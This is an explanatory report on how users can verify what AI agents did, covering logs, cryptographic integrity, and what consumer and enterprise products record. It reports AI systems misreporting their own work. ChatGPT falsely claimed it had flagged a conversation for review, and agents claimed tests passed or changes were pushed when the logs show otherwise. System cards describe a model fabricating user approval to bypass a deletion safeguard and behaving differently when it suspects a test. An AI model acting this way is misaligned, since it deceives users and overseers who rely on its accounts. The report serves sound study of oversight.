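# Giving ordinary users verifiable records of what an AI system did and did not do

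## The claims a user may want to check and the parties who could record them

A verifiable record of an AI system's actions lets a person check what the system did or did not do without relying on the word of the system or the company behind it. The subject mainly concerns AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to do things such as send email, edit files or buy things. A chatbot that only answers questions puts its answer on the screen, but an agent does most of its work out of sight and then writes a short message about it. That message is a self-report, written by the same model that did the work. The other common source of information is a history page kept by the provider, the company that runs the product and normally holds its logs.

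Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for agent activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They assessed three ways to learn where and how people use agents: identifiers that mark a message or request as coming from an agent, real-time monitoring, and logs of "certain inputs and outputs of an agent". The company that serves the agent would keep one log, and the companies whose tools the agent calls could keep others. They intended the logs mostly for investigators, regulators and researchers who need to trace a harm to its cause. They did not call for immediate adoption, partly because the log of an agent that handles much of a person's life amounts to a record of that person.

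### A cancelled gym membership

Consider an invented case. A woman wants to leave her gym. She asks an agent that can use her mailbox and a web browser to cancel the membership by email, and she tells it not to touch her bank account. A few minutes later the agent reports: "I sent the cancellation" and "I did not open your bank account." The product also offers an action log, which is a list of the events in a session that software writes and the model does not compose. It has four entries:

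1. Search the mailbox
2. Open the gym's web page
3. Draft the email
4. Send the email

The log is consistent with both of the agent's statements. How strongly it supports them depends on who wrote it and what that writer could observe.

### From request to result

The model inside an agent can only request that an email be sent. It does this by outputting a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. Here, the call names a "send" tool and gives the gym's address and the text of the message. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Another program, the harness, has to carry out the call and pass the result back.

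*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's message with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text it has already sent, and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message. A single request can set off hundreds of calls. If the model makes one call at a time, the gym case needs only five rounds, four that end in tool calls and a fifth that produces the report.

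The model receives earlier steps of the session only as text from the harness, and in Codex, a shorter substitute replaces that text once a conversation grows too long. The statement "I sent the cancellation" therefore depends on the result the harness returned after the fourth call. If that result read "sent" and the message later bounced, the model would need another tool call to detect the bounce.

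The harness handles every call and result, so it usually writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. But the harness does not observe everything directly. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and page fetching, on its own servers, and the application receives a list of what ran and what came back. If the agent had opened the gym's page this way, the second entry in the log would be a copy of what the provider reported.

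Several other parties could keep a record of the same few minutes, and each can observe a different part of them.

| Party | What it can observe in the gym case | What it could record |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Her own request, the final message and whatever the product displays in between | A saved copy of the conversation |
| The model | The text that the harness sends it | The self-report |
| The harness | The tool calls it receives and the results it passes back | The action log |
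| The mail tool | The searches, drafts and messages that pass through it, but no web browsing | A log of its own calls |
| Her mail company | Access to the mailbox and the outgoing message | A delivery log |
| The gym | The visit to its web page, and the email once it arrives | A web server log and the email itself |
| The bank | Any login to her account, though perhaps not whether she or the agent made it | A login history |
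| The provider | The text going to and from the model, and what its own staff and systems later do with that text | Stored conversations and a log of who opened them |

In many consumer products, one company supplies the model, runs the harness and keeps the history page, so the same company writes the records in three of the rows. A person who combines a harness from one source with a model from another is better placed, because the model's provider may hold a second record. In one set of test runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a ledger they had kept outside the harness. Such a copy shows what the model requested and what the harness sent it, but not whether the email reached the gym.

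Some agents run entirely on the user's own machine. Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History* that no company then controls a central log and nobody guarantees that a record exists. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of every action an agent takes on their hardware.

Unlike the other parties, the mail company, the gym and the bank take part in the events but usually have no share in running the agent. Such a party is a second writer if it keeps its own record outside the harness. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects to ordinary agent logs because the party under observation also does the recording, and proposes that the service receiving a call sign a statement of what it received. Each such record is narrow because, as Chan and colleagues noted, a tool's provider knows only about the outputs that concern its own service. The bank's login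 history doesn't show the email to the gym, and a service that the agent never contacts has nothing to sign.

### Four kinds of claim

Users may want to check claims that the AI did something, such as "I added the meeting to your calendar" or "I sent the cancellation." One believable record of one event can settle such a claim if the user reads the claim narrowly. Suppose an agent emails a gym to cancel a membership. The harness passes the message to the mail tool, the mail company accepts it, the gym's server receives it, and someone at the gym closes the account. The entry "send the email" in the agent's log supports the first of these events, and the mail company's delivery log can provide evidence of events up to the third. Only the gym can confirm that the account was closed. A user who reads "sent" as "cancelled" is assuming more than the agent claimed or its log shows.

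Other claims are about what the AI did not do, such as "I did not open your bank account" or "I only read the emails from the gym". A single trustworthy record of a login would refute the claim about the bank, but no single entry could confirm it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) formalizes this for claims that every action of an agent obeyed a rule. One authenticated violation contradicts such a claim, but supporting it requires records in which any violation would have appeared. A log that doesn't mention the bank is therefore good evidence only if it would have recorded a visit to the bank.

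An agent may also promise to act later. Suppose it adds, "I'll check on Friday whether the gym has replied." There is no action to record yet. In the cycle that Bolin describes, the agent's message to the user ends the turn and returns control to her, so nothing more happens until something restarts the cycle, such as a new message from her or a timer set by the product. On the day of the promise, she can check whether such a timer exists, for example as an entry in a list of scheduled tasks. On Friday, she can check the promised action like any other claim that the AI did something.

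The remaining claims concern what the provider did or did not do with the conversation: whether it stored the text, let an employee read it, or reported it to the police. The four log entries don't cover any of this, because these events take place on the provider's computers, outside the agent's session and often after it has ended. A promise not to store a conversation still allows automatic inspection of every line, because, as Chan and colleagues pointed out, a company can screen text for abuse as it passes through without keeping a log. They also noted that Google, under its "no-logging" offer to business customers at the time, kept logs for 72 hours. Bolin mentions in passing that under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement OpenAI offers some customers, the company keeps a customer's decryption key but not the customer's data. A user cannot tell from the chat window whether a provider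 keeps to such terms.

### What "verifiable" means

Here, a claim is verifiable if a person can check it without having to trust the party who makes it. Dai and colleagues make the same distinction for records. They call a record "evidentiary" if an absent person can check it without trusting its writer. A record that only its own writer vouches for is "hearsay", after the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct do not prove that conduct. A provider's action log fails this test because the user still has to trust the provider, although the log adds detail to the agent's report. The mail company's delivery log passes the test for the claim "I sent the cancellation", unless the same company runs both the mailbox and the agent.

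The woman who consults her mail company still has to trust it to keep accurate logs, though it has no obvious reason to cover for the agent. Because some trust of this kind always remains, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends against using the label "verified" on its own. A product that uses the word should state who did the checking, what evidence they used, how separate they were from the actor, and where the checking stopped.

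A claim also has to be definite enough to check. Zhao requires four things before anyone looks at the records: the exact rule, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and a way of deciding the claim from those records. "I did not open your bank account" meets none of these requirements. The mailbox search may have turned up a bank statement, and the woman might count reading it as opening her account. The sentence also doesn't specify the bank or whether it covers only this session. A checkable version would be that nobody logged in to her account at a named bank between 10:00 and 10:15 that morning, according to the bank's own login history. If the bank has lost its history for that period, the claim is undecidable. Zhao treats this as a verdict in its own right, to be given along with the name of the missing record.

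### Hashes, signatures and the missing entry

Almost every proposal for better records uses two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies functions that turn a message of practically any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for SHA-256. Any change to the message almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct two messages with the same string. If the woman saves the hash of her four-entry log today, she can compute the hash of the provider's copy next year and compare the two to find out whether anyone has altered an entry. She needs to use the hash she saved herself, because anyone who can edit the log can also compute a new hash for it.

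A digital signature adds the identity of the signer. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Only the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that the data has not changed since signing and that a holder of the secret key signed it. It does not show whether the data was true. Structures such as hash chains and Merkle trees apply the same ideas to logs that grow.

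These tools protect integrity, which means that recorded entries have not changed since someone wrote them. Completeness is a separate property, which means that every event of the relevant kind was recorded. Zhao notes that financial auditors have long made a similar distinction between whether the recorded events happened and whether every event that happened was recorded.

Suppose the agent did open the bank's web page, but the harness signed the log without an entry for that visit. The hash matches, the signature is valid, and all four entries are true and unaltered. The woman can still use the log as some evidence for "I sent the cancellation", because that claim needs only the fourth entry. But the log gives her no evidence for "I did not open your bank account", and a stronger signature would not change that. To discover the missing entry, she needs a record that the harness did not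 write, most obviously the bank's login history.

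## How far an AI's own account of its work matches what it did

In 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI, but it had no means of doing so. Over about three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, it had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that after Brooks realized ChatGPT was feeding a delusion, it told him it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by ..." and described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

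According to Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, when Brooks asked for proof, the chatbot answered that the conversation had automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag" and that it had also triggered the flag manually. As in this case, a user who asks a model for evidence of its own claim gets another self-report.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole exchange and published an analysis in October 2025. In the passage that Wilkins quotes, Brooks tries to file a report and "ChatGPT makes a bunch of false promises". Adler explains that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or access the system that flags conversations to OpenAI. Although he had worked there for four years, the messages made him doubt his own knowledge, so he asked OpenAI whether it had added such a function, and it confirmed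 that it had not. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

No tool for sending such a report existed, so a list of ChatGPT's tool calls would have shown that the claim was false. The list would not have shown whether OpenAI had flagged the conversation in some other way. Adler told Nolan that the company had classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, which could detect that the chatbot was agreeing with Brooks too readily. Neither Brooks nor the model could see what those programs had recorded.

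The false assurance could also have discouraged a real report, because someone who believes the chatbot has already sent one has little reason to file another. According to OpenAI's help page, users report conversations themselves, through a web form or from the message in question. Brooks did write to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, and by Adler's account the answers were mostly generic, with advice on personalization settings. Brooks later sued the company in California, and Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out his side.

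### Promises of work in the background

Chatbots also make false claims about work in progress. Suppose a user asks for a long market study and the chatbot replies, "I'm working on it and will have it ready by this evening." The model does no further work after sending that reply unless the product restarts it. If the user returns that evening and asks how the study is going, the model may well give another assurance.

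OpenAI has acknowledged that this happens to real users. *GPT-5.2 "Thinking" Architecture* (2025), a blog post by aieliteworld, quotes the company's system card for GPT-5.2, which describes the model and the tests OpenAI ran on it. The quoted passage describes the model "claiming to do work in the background when no work was occurring" during ordinary use. The post also gives a deception rate of 1.6%, but that figure covers all kinds of deception, so it does not show how often the model invented background work.

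A user cannot dismiss every promise to keep working, because some products now do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an appendix on dots, which the company describes as "always-on agents". "I'll keep working on this tonight" may therefore be true in one OpenAI product and false in another. The user needs to know whether anything is running, and the model's assurance is poor evidence of that.

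### Self-reports and logs in 5,851 coding sessions

These failures are conspicuous, and we can learn little from them about how an ordinary self-report compares with the work behind it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for coding agents. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions come from Anthropic's Claude Code.

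For each session, the study compared the agent's announced plan, the harness's log of tool calls, and the agent's final message, which was treated as its self-report. A language model split the plans and reports into separate statements. Fixed rules then sorted the planned, executed and reported steps into six types, such as running commands, reading and writing.

They define *omission* as the share of actions in the log that no claim in the report refers to:

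omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Each claim can match at most one action. In the example of the cancelled gym membership, the report mentioned one of the log's four entries, sending the email, so omission would be 0.75. Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 coding sessions that had both a report and a log, so reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the logged actions.

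That result is best read mainly as a measure of how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. With those numbers, omission cannot fall below 0.93, even if every claim is accurate and refers to a different action. The one-match rule also counts a sentence such as "I updated all the test files" as covering a single edit.

*Recoverability* is the extent to which a reader could rebuild the log from the report. The researchers gave a language model only the report and told it to list the types of action the text implied, without adding steps just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. They scored each list against the log with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only when a list contains few wrong items and misses few right ones. For the gym report, a list that included only sending the email would have no wrong items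 but would miss three of the four right ones, for an F1 of 0.4. The coding reports had a mean F1 of 0.202 and a median of 0.143. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log. Even a perfect score would show only how many reads, edits and commands there were, not their order or which files they touched.

A summary has to omit most steps because, as the paper notes, a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. An agent that reads thirty files to correct one line can leave twenty-nine of them out of its report without misleading anyone. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written, so a thin report is little evidence that the work went badly. But a reader may not be able to tell a report that leaves out only routine steps from one that leaves out a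 step she would have objected to.

Of the 20,641 claims in the reports, about 63% were about things the agent had done, 32% were about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", and 5% were about things the agent had not done. The researchers counted a claim like "I did not modify the config" as supported if no entry in the log touched that file, which is sound only if the log would have recorded such a change.

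Claims about outcomes caused the most trouble. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass." The log contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, but every command was a text search through the test files, and none ran a test. In another session, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the project, but the log contained no push and ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think that in such cases the agent may have "believed" it had reached the state it described, and then reported it as though it had observed it.

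The study also put the rate of unsupported claims at 35.3%, but this figure is too unreliable to count as a finding. Where simple rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. The researchers then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had marked 67% of them as supported, while the researchers marked 36%. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers report this failure and draw no conclusions from the rate. The hand-checked sample cannot provide a replacement rate, because they chose its claims to cover each kind of verdict, not to represent all reports.

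### When the agent leaves its plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, and many users will read the final report with that plan in mind. In the same study, agents abandoned on average 27.7% of the steps they had announced. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between leaving the plan and later corrections by the developer, the only available measure of whether the work was worse. An agent that finds a better approach after reading the code should change its plan.

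To test whether an AI's report reflects departures from its plan, the researchers defined *divergence* as the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. They then calculated a *repair index* by taking the share of the report's steps that match the plan in order and subtracting the share that match the log in order. A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the logged work.

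Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and stops, then reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median index was exactly zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose with the agent's divergence from its plan (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when it had departed furthest.

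Some of this link may come from the measures themselves, since both use the same log, and a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report left 95% of the effect, so length is an unlikely explanation, but the number of action types could still explain part of the link. The result also covers only the order of steps, not intent or whether the stated outcomes were true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favor coherent stories, or that agents may use the plan as a template for the summary, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

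If the drift is real, a developer who approved a plan and then reads a report that resembles it will probably conclude that the agent followed the plan, even when it did not.

### Rates of false reports in system cards

Developers can test for false reports directly because they hold the full record of what a model did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, gives a rate for "Lying about its own work". The company examined episodes of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. An automatic classifier flagged an episode when the model's final report on its work contradicted what it had done.

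On training tasks the compared models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of them, and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6. Rates for more recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, and the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.18%.

This is good evidence of improvement, since the same judge graded every model, but it is a much weaker estimate of how often users receive false reports. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it will miss some less obvious ones. The episodes are also training tasks, and models often treat them that way. Early in this stage of training, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of the longer coding episodes, although the instructions had not mentioned one.

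Different tests can give very different rates for the same model. Digital Applied (2026), in a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cites a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work. It gives 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, which the September classifier flagged in 0.46% of episodes. Such rates depend on how often the test leaves the model with a failure it should disclose and on what the testers count as dishonest, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold in everyday use.

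Anthropic's accounts of how its own staff use its models are closer to ordinary work, though they provide more examples than rates. *Mythos 5 Failure Log (2026)* recounts that the June card drew on 886 internal sessions and described six recurring failures of Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts, much like the agent that reported that its tests had passed without running any.

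The September card reports rarer and stranger cases with Fable 5.1. In one, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a made-up quotation from the user. In another, someone had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that received no human response. It claimed that a person, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the count. Anthropic found the first kind of behavior in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and the second in fewer than 0.001%. Both cases matter for the design of records because another program or person was relying on the model's own account as the record.

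OpenAI reports a broader measure for GPT-6 Astra, also from September. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That count combines many kinds of misbehavior, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of false reports. In a later correction to the card, OpenAI added that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

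One reason for that caution is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity during simulated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts its judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. A model might report more honestly under test than at work, and the published rates do not rule this out.

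A model's honesty also depends on who gives it instructions. The September card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the standing instructions from the company that deploys the model) told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than those models did if it judged the harm to be low. Users normally cannot see the system prompt.

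### Training models to admit failures

Developers can also try to make the self-report more honest. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession when asked, after it has given its answer. The confession is a separate account of where the model fell short of its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents do not affect the reward for the original answer. An agent that falsely claimed to have run tests would therefore lose no reward by admitting this in its confession.

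The method relies on the truth being easier to produce than a consistent cover-up. The results gave this some support, since when the model lied or left out a shortcoming in its main answer, it often admitted it in the confession. Training made confessions only modestly more honest.

A confession would be useful to an ordinary user because it is short, in plain language, and covers what a summary tends to leave out. A developer who reads "I did not run the tests" knows what to do next far sooner than one who reads a log of 59 actions. A confession could also cover things no log contains, such as that the agent was guessing. Software that compares a model's statements with signed receipts can also catch some false claims, but only where a receipt exists.

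But a confession is still a self-report. If it contains no admission, the user needs another record to tell whether the model had nothing to admit or failed to admit it. Even an honest model cannot confess errors it is unaware of, such as mistaking a text search for a test run.

Some information never reaches the model, such as whether an email bounced after its last turn or what the provider's staff do with a conversation. An accurate answer to Brooks would have been that ChatGPT could not report anything to OpenAI and had no information about whether anyone there would read his messages. That answer would not have given him a record, but he would have learned that he had to file the report himself.

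## What current products record and let their users see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let people watch an agent's steps while it works. Anyone who comes back later finds much less, mostly the saved conversation. In the gym membership case, the woman would reopen the chat and scroll through whatever the product had displayed before the message "I sent the cancellation."

The table compares four consumer agent products, based mainly on the companies' own help pages: OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

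| Product | What the user can see afterwards | Who writes it | Export | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, with its cloud browser | The conversation, including progress, requests for approval and results | OpenAI | A ZIP file of chats and account data | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days on OpenAI's systems, with exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | The saved session and the files it produced | Anthropic | A file of conversations and account data | Until the user deletes the task, then up to 30 days on Anthropic's systems |
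| Gemini in Chrome, with auto browse | The chat, and a marked entry in Chrome's history for each site visited | Google, partly through the browser on the user's computer | The help page describes none | The user can delete both; the help page gives no period |
| Copilot Actions on Windows, in preview | Microsoft describes no log viewer for home users | Microsoft | The help page describes none | The help page gives no period |

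In every row, the company that runs the agent also writes the record, much as the harness did in all sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited. None of the four pages describes a way to tell whether a record is complete, such as numbering entries in sequence so that a deleted one leaves a gap.

### Screenshots, memory and records the user cannot open

A screenshot can be better evidence than a list of steps. If the gym's website displays "Your membership has ended", the words in the picture come from the gym, not the model. OpenAI's earlier product, ChatGPT agent, worked from screenshots of its browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the screenshots and the agent's browsing history stayed in the chat until the user deleted it, and OpenAI then erased them within 90 days. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, which protected her passwords but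 left a gap in the pictures.

ChatGPT Work has replaced that product. OpenAI advises users of its cloud browser to check screenshots during a task but does not say how long it keeps them. Gemini Agent, an experimental Google feature, also takes screenshots of what it does in its remote browser. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that public links to shared chats include these screenshots.

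Some records, including some screenshots, are held only by the provider. In Claude Cowork's Auto mode, Claude works without asking the user about every step, and an automated check reviews most actions before they run. When Claude uses a browser, the check can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. Anthropic's page describes no way for the user to open that record. OpenAI logged every time its staff opened a user's ChatGPT agent content, but its product page doesn't offer users that log.

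Auto mode also removes evidence that users would otherwise have from memory. In Manual mode, Claude pauses before most uses of a connected service, and the user chooses Allow or Deny. A user who has approved "send this email to the gym" has a reason to believe that the agent at least tried to send it. Anthropic is making Auto the default on most consumer plans.

Agents can also change what they remember about a person. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says users can view everything Claude remembers about them, sorted by topic, and edit or delete any of it. That view lets the woman check whether Claude has stored her bank's name. She would need a dated list of changes to find out which session added the name, or whether Claude had replaced something it stored last month, because a view of current contents would not show either.

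### Pages visited in Chrome

Google's browser agent, auto browse, leaves a second trace in Chrome's ordinary browsing history, which is directly relevant to a claim such as "I did not open your bank account." The model runs in Google's cloud, but the scrolling, clicking and typing happen on the user's device, in a tab of their own Chrome browser, as 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) explains. Chrome marks the sites the agent visits with an icon in the history. Venkat reports in *Chrome’s AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* that Chrome's history search now also sorts its results under two headings, "You" and "Auto browse".

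The model does not write this list, so errors in the model's summary do not carry over into it. That matters because Google warns that Gemini may confirm a task is done when it is not. If the woman found her bank under "Auto browse", she would have good reason to reject the agent's denial.

Not finding a visit to the bank's site in the browser history would be weaker evidence than finding one. The history lists sites but not what the agent typed or clicked on them. Gemini can also use connected apps such as Gmail, so it might read a bank statement there without visiting the bank's site. Anyone using the browser can delete entries from the history.

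Gemini Spark, another Google agent that can use auto browse, can work in the user's own Chrome or in a remote browser, so Google notes that browsing data may end up in two places. If she shuts her laptop before the task is finished, Spark might continue in the remote browser. This can also happen after she clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, because Gemini then tries to continue the task another way. To cancel the task completely, she has to use a different Stop button, in Spark's own text box. The history in her own Chrome is therefore good evidence only about the work done there.

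### Exports and deletion

An export gives users a copy that the provider can no longer change. OpenAI's export is a ZIP file containing their conversations, other account data and a viewer that opens in a browser. It can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link then expires after 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. Claude's download link also expires after 24 hours, and users can request an export from the website or desktop app but not from a phone, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*.

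Users can find old conversations in these files, but can't use them to confirm that nothing is missing. OpenAI tells users whose export seems incomplete to search it for the conversations they need and, if those are not there, to send support a description of what is missing and approximate dates. Users can only do this for conversations they remember. Anthropic says its export contains "conversation data" but doesn't specify whether this includes every tool call in a Cowork session.

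Users of both products can delete their own records, which matters for privacy but also destroys evidence. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it and then normally removes it within 30 days, and an export made afterwards can't recover it. The companies don't describe any tool for users to edit past steps. But a provider could alter a conversation stored on its own servers, and a user without an earlier copy would have nothing to compare it with.

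Products also change quickly. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and discontinued it less than nine months later, as PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* reports. People who may need to show what an agent did a year earlier are safer keeping their own copy of the record than relying on the product's history page.

### Windows and the promised audit log

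Microsoft has set itself a more demanding standard than the other three companies. Its principles for AI agents on Windows require agents to produce logs of their activities, and "Windows should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log," meaning a log in which later changes can be detected. The agent and Windows would then each produce a record of the same work. Windows could provide a record from a separate company when another company made the agent, but Microsoft would be responsible for both records of its own Copilot's work.

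Windows first has to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A program normally runs under the account of whoever started it, so if an agent deletes a file, the user appears to have deleted it. Microsoft therefore gives each agent a separate account on the computer. The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a Windows session with its own desktop that runs alongside the user's session. Windows can then attribute an action to the agent's account instead of the user's.

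The workspace also limits what the agent can reach. An agent may request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In later preview versions, the user can set each agent's access to always allow, ask every time, or never allow. These settings are useful evidence of what an agent could open, but they don't record what it opened.

Microsoft has released these parts in stages:

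- In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the separate accounts and the workspace as building blocks for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a person's apps.
- In November, Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025) described the workspace as "auditable" and in private preview. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced an Agent ID, separate from the user's ID, that would make it possible to audit every action an agent takes.
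- In December, Microsoft extended the preview so that agents' connections to other apps and system tools also run inside the workspace by default.
- In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers confine an agent and attribute everything it does in its container to its own identity. The first release supports only sessions without an interactive desktop.

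The separate accounts and the workspace exist, at least for people who test early versions of Windows, but the tamper-evident log was still a principle in the documents Microsoft published up to June 2026. In the June announcement, Microsoft promises "full auditability" but doesn't mention tamper evidence or any screen on which a home user could read a log. VentureBeat's *Microsoft remakes Windows for an era of autonomous AI agents* reported in the present tense that the system keeps detailed audit logs separating agent actions from user actions. Windows may well record such events, but a log can attribute actions correctly without revealing whether it was later changed.

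Microsoft intends the viewing tools mainly for organizations. In November 2025 it promised that IT administrators could observe agents with their usual event log tools. In June 2026 it said IT teams would monitor agents on Windows through Agent 365, its service for managing agents. A home user often administers her own PC, so she might find some of these events in Windows' built-in event viewer. Microsoft hasn't described how she would recognize them or connect them to a task she gave the agent.

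Even a finished log of this kind would cover only what happens on the computer. It could show that the agent's account opened a bank statement in the Documents folder, but not that the gym accepted the cancellation.

### What business customers receive

Companies that buy the same AI products can get records built for auditors. Anthropic offers its Enterprise customers a Compliance API, which lets a customer's own software collect records. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the API now returns a transcript of each session in those two products, including prompts, responses and tool calls, along with a verified user ID and timestamps. The feature is in beta and does not cover some versions of Claude Code, including the one on the web.

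Besides the transcripts, there are other records. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, describes an activity feed that lists events such as logins and that Anthropic keeps for six years. Customers can also send operational data from Claude to their own monitoring dashboards. Organization owners can export audit logs for the past 180 days, but these do not contain the titles or text of chats, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*.

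OpenAI provides a similar service to its Enterprise customers and to universities. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes its log events as "immutable, append-only", meaning that new entries can be added but nobody can change old ones. It doesn't describe a hash or signature that would let a customer check this. Fast access helps the customer more, because new entries become available within minutes, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, and a company that downloads them continuously soon has its own copy. A company that wants a long record has to download the logs anyway, because OpenAI keeps them for only 30 days.

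The logs cover a wide range of events. Elastic, whose software collects such logs, lists tool calls in Codex, requests to connected apps, and runs and memory access by a company's custom agents. But business customers have gaps in their records too. The compliance logs included conversations with the old ChatGPT agent but not its individual actions. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* reports that the logs for the agent's replacement also provide prompts and responses but not files, actions or tool calls. Harmonic sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but it sensibly recommends that companies also collect logs from the services the agent accesses, such as Slack and Google Drive.

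A consumer therefore lacks several things that a large company can buy. She has no activity feed, and her own software can't collect new entries as they appear. She can't have a transcript kept for a set number of years, and she has nobody whose job is to read it. An Enterprise customer still depends on the provider to write the entries, and its record may start late. Anthropic warns administrators that it captures some events, and the transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, only while the Compliance API is switched on. An investigator who finds no entry for a given day has to confirm that recording was on that day before drawing any conclusion.

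These records belong to the organization, which can leave its employees worse off than consumers. OpenAI does not let people in Business or Enterprise workspaces export their own data, and on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans only the Primary Owner, the organization's top administrator, can export data. If an employer accuses an employee of deleting a client's files, she might need the agent's log to show that she never asked for the deletion, and she would have to request it from that employer.

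### A log file on the user's own computer

Some coding agents store their records on the user's computer. When Claude Code runs locally, it saves a transcript of each session in a folder in the user's profile. Zhang complained that nobody guarantees a record of what an agent does on a person's own hardware, but in this case one does exist. The desktop app does not encrypt the conversations it stores, so their protection depends on whether the user has encrypted the whole disk, according to Anthropic's *Data storage*.

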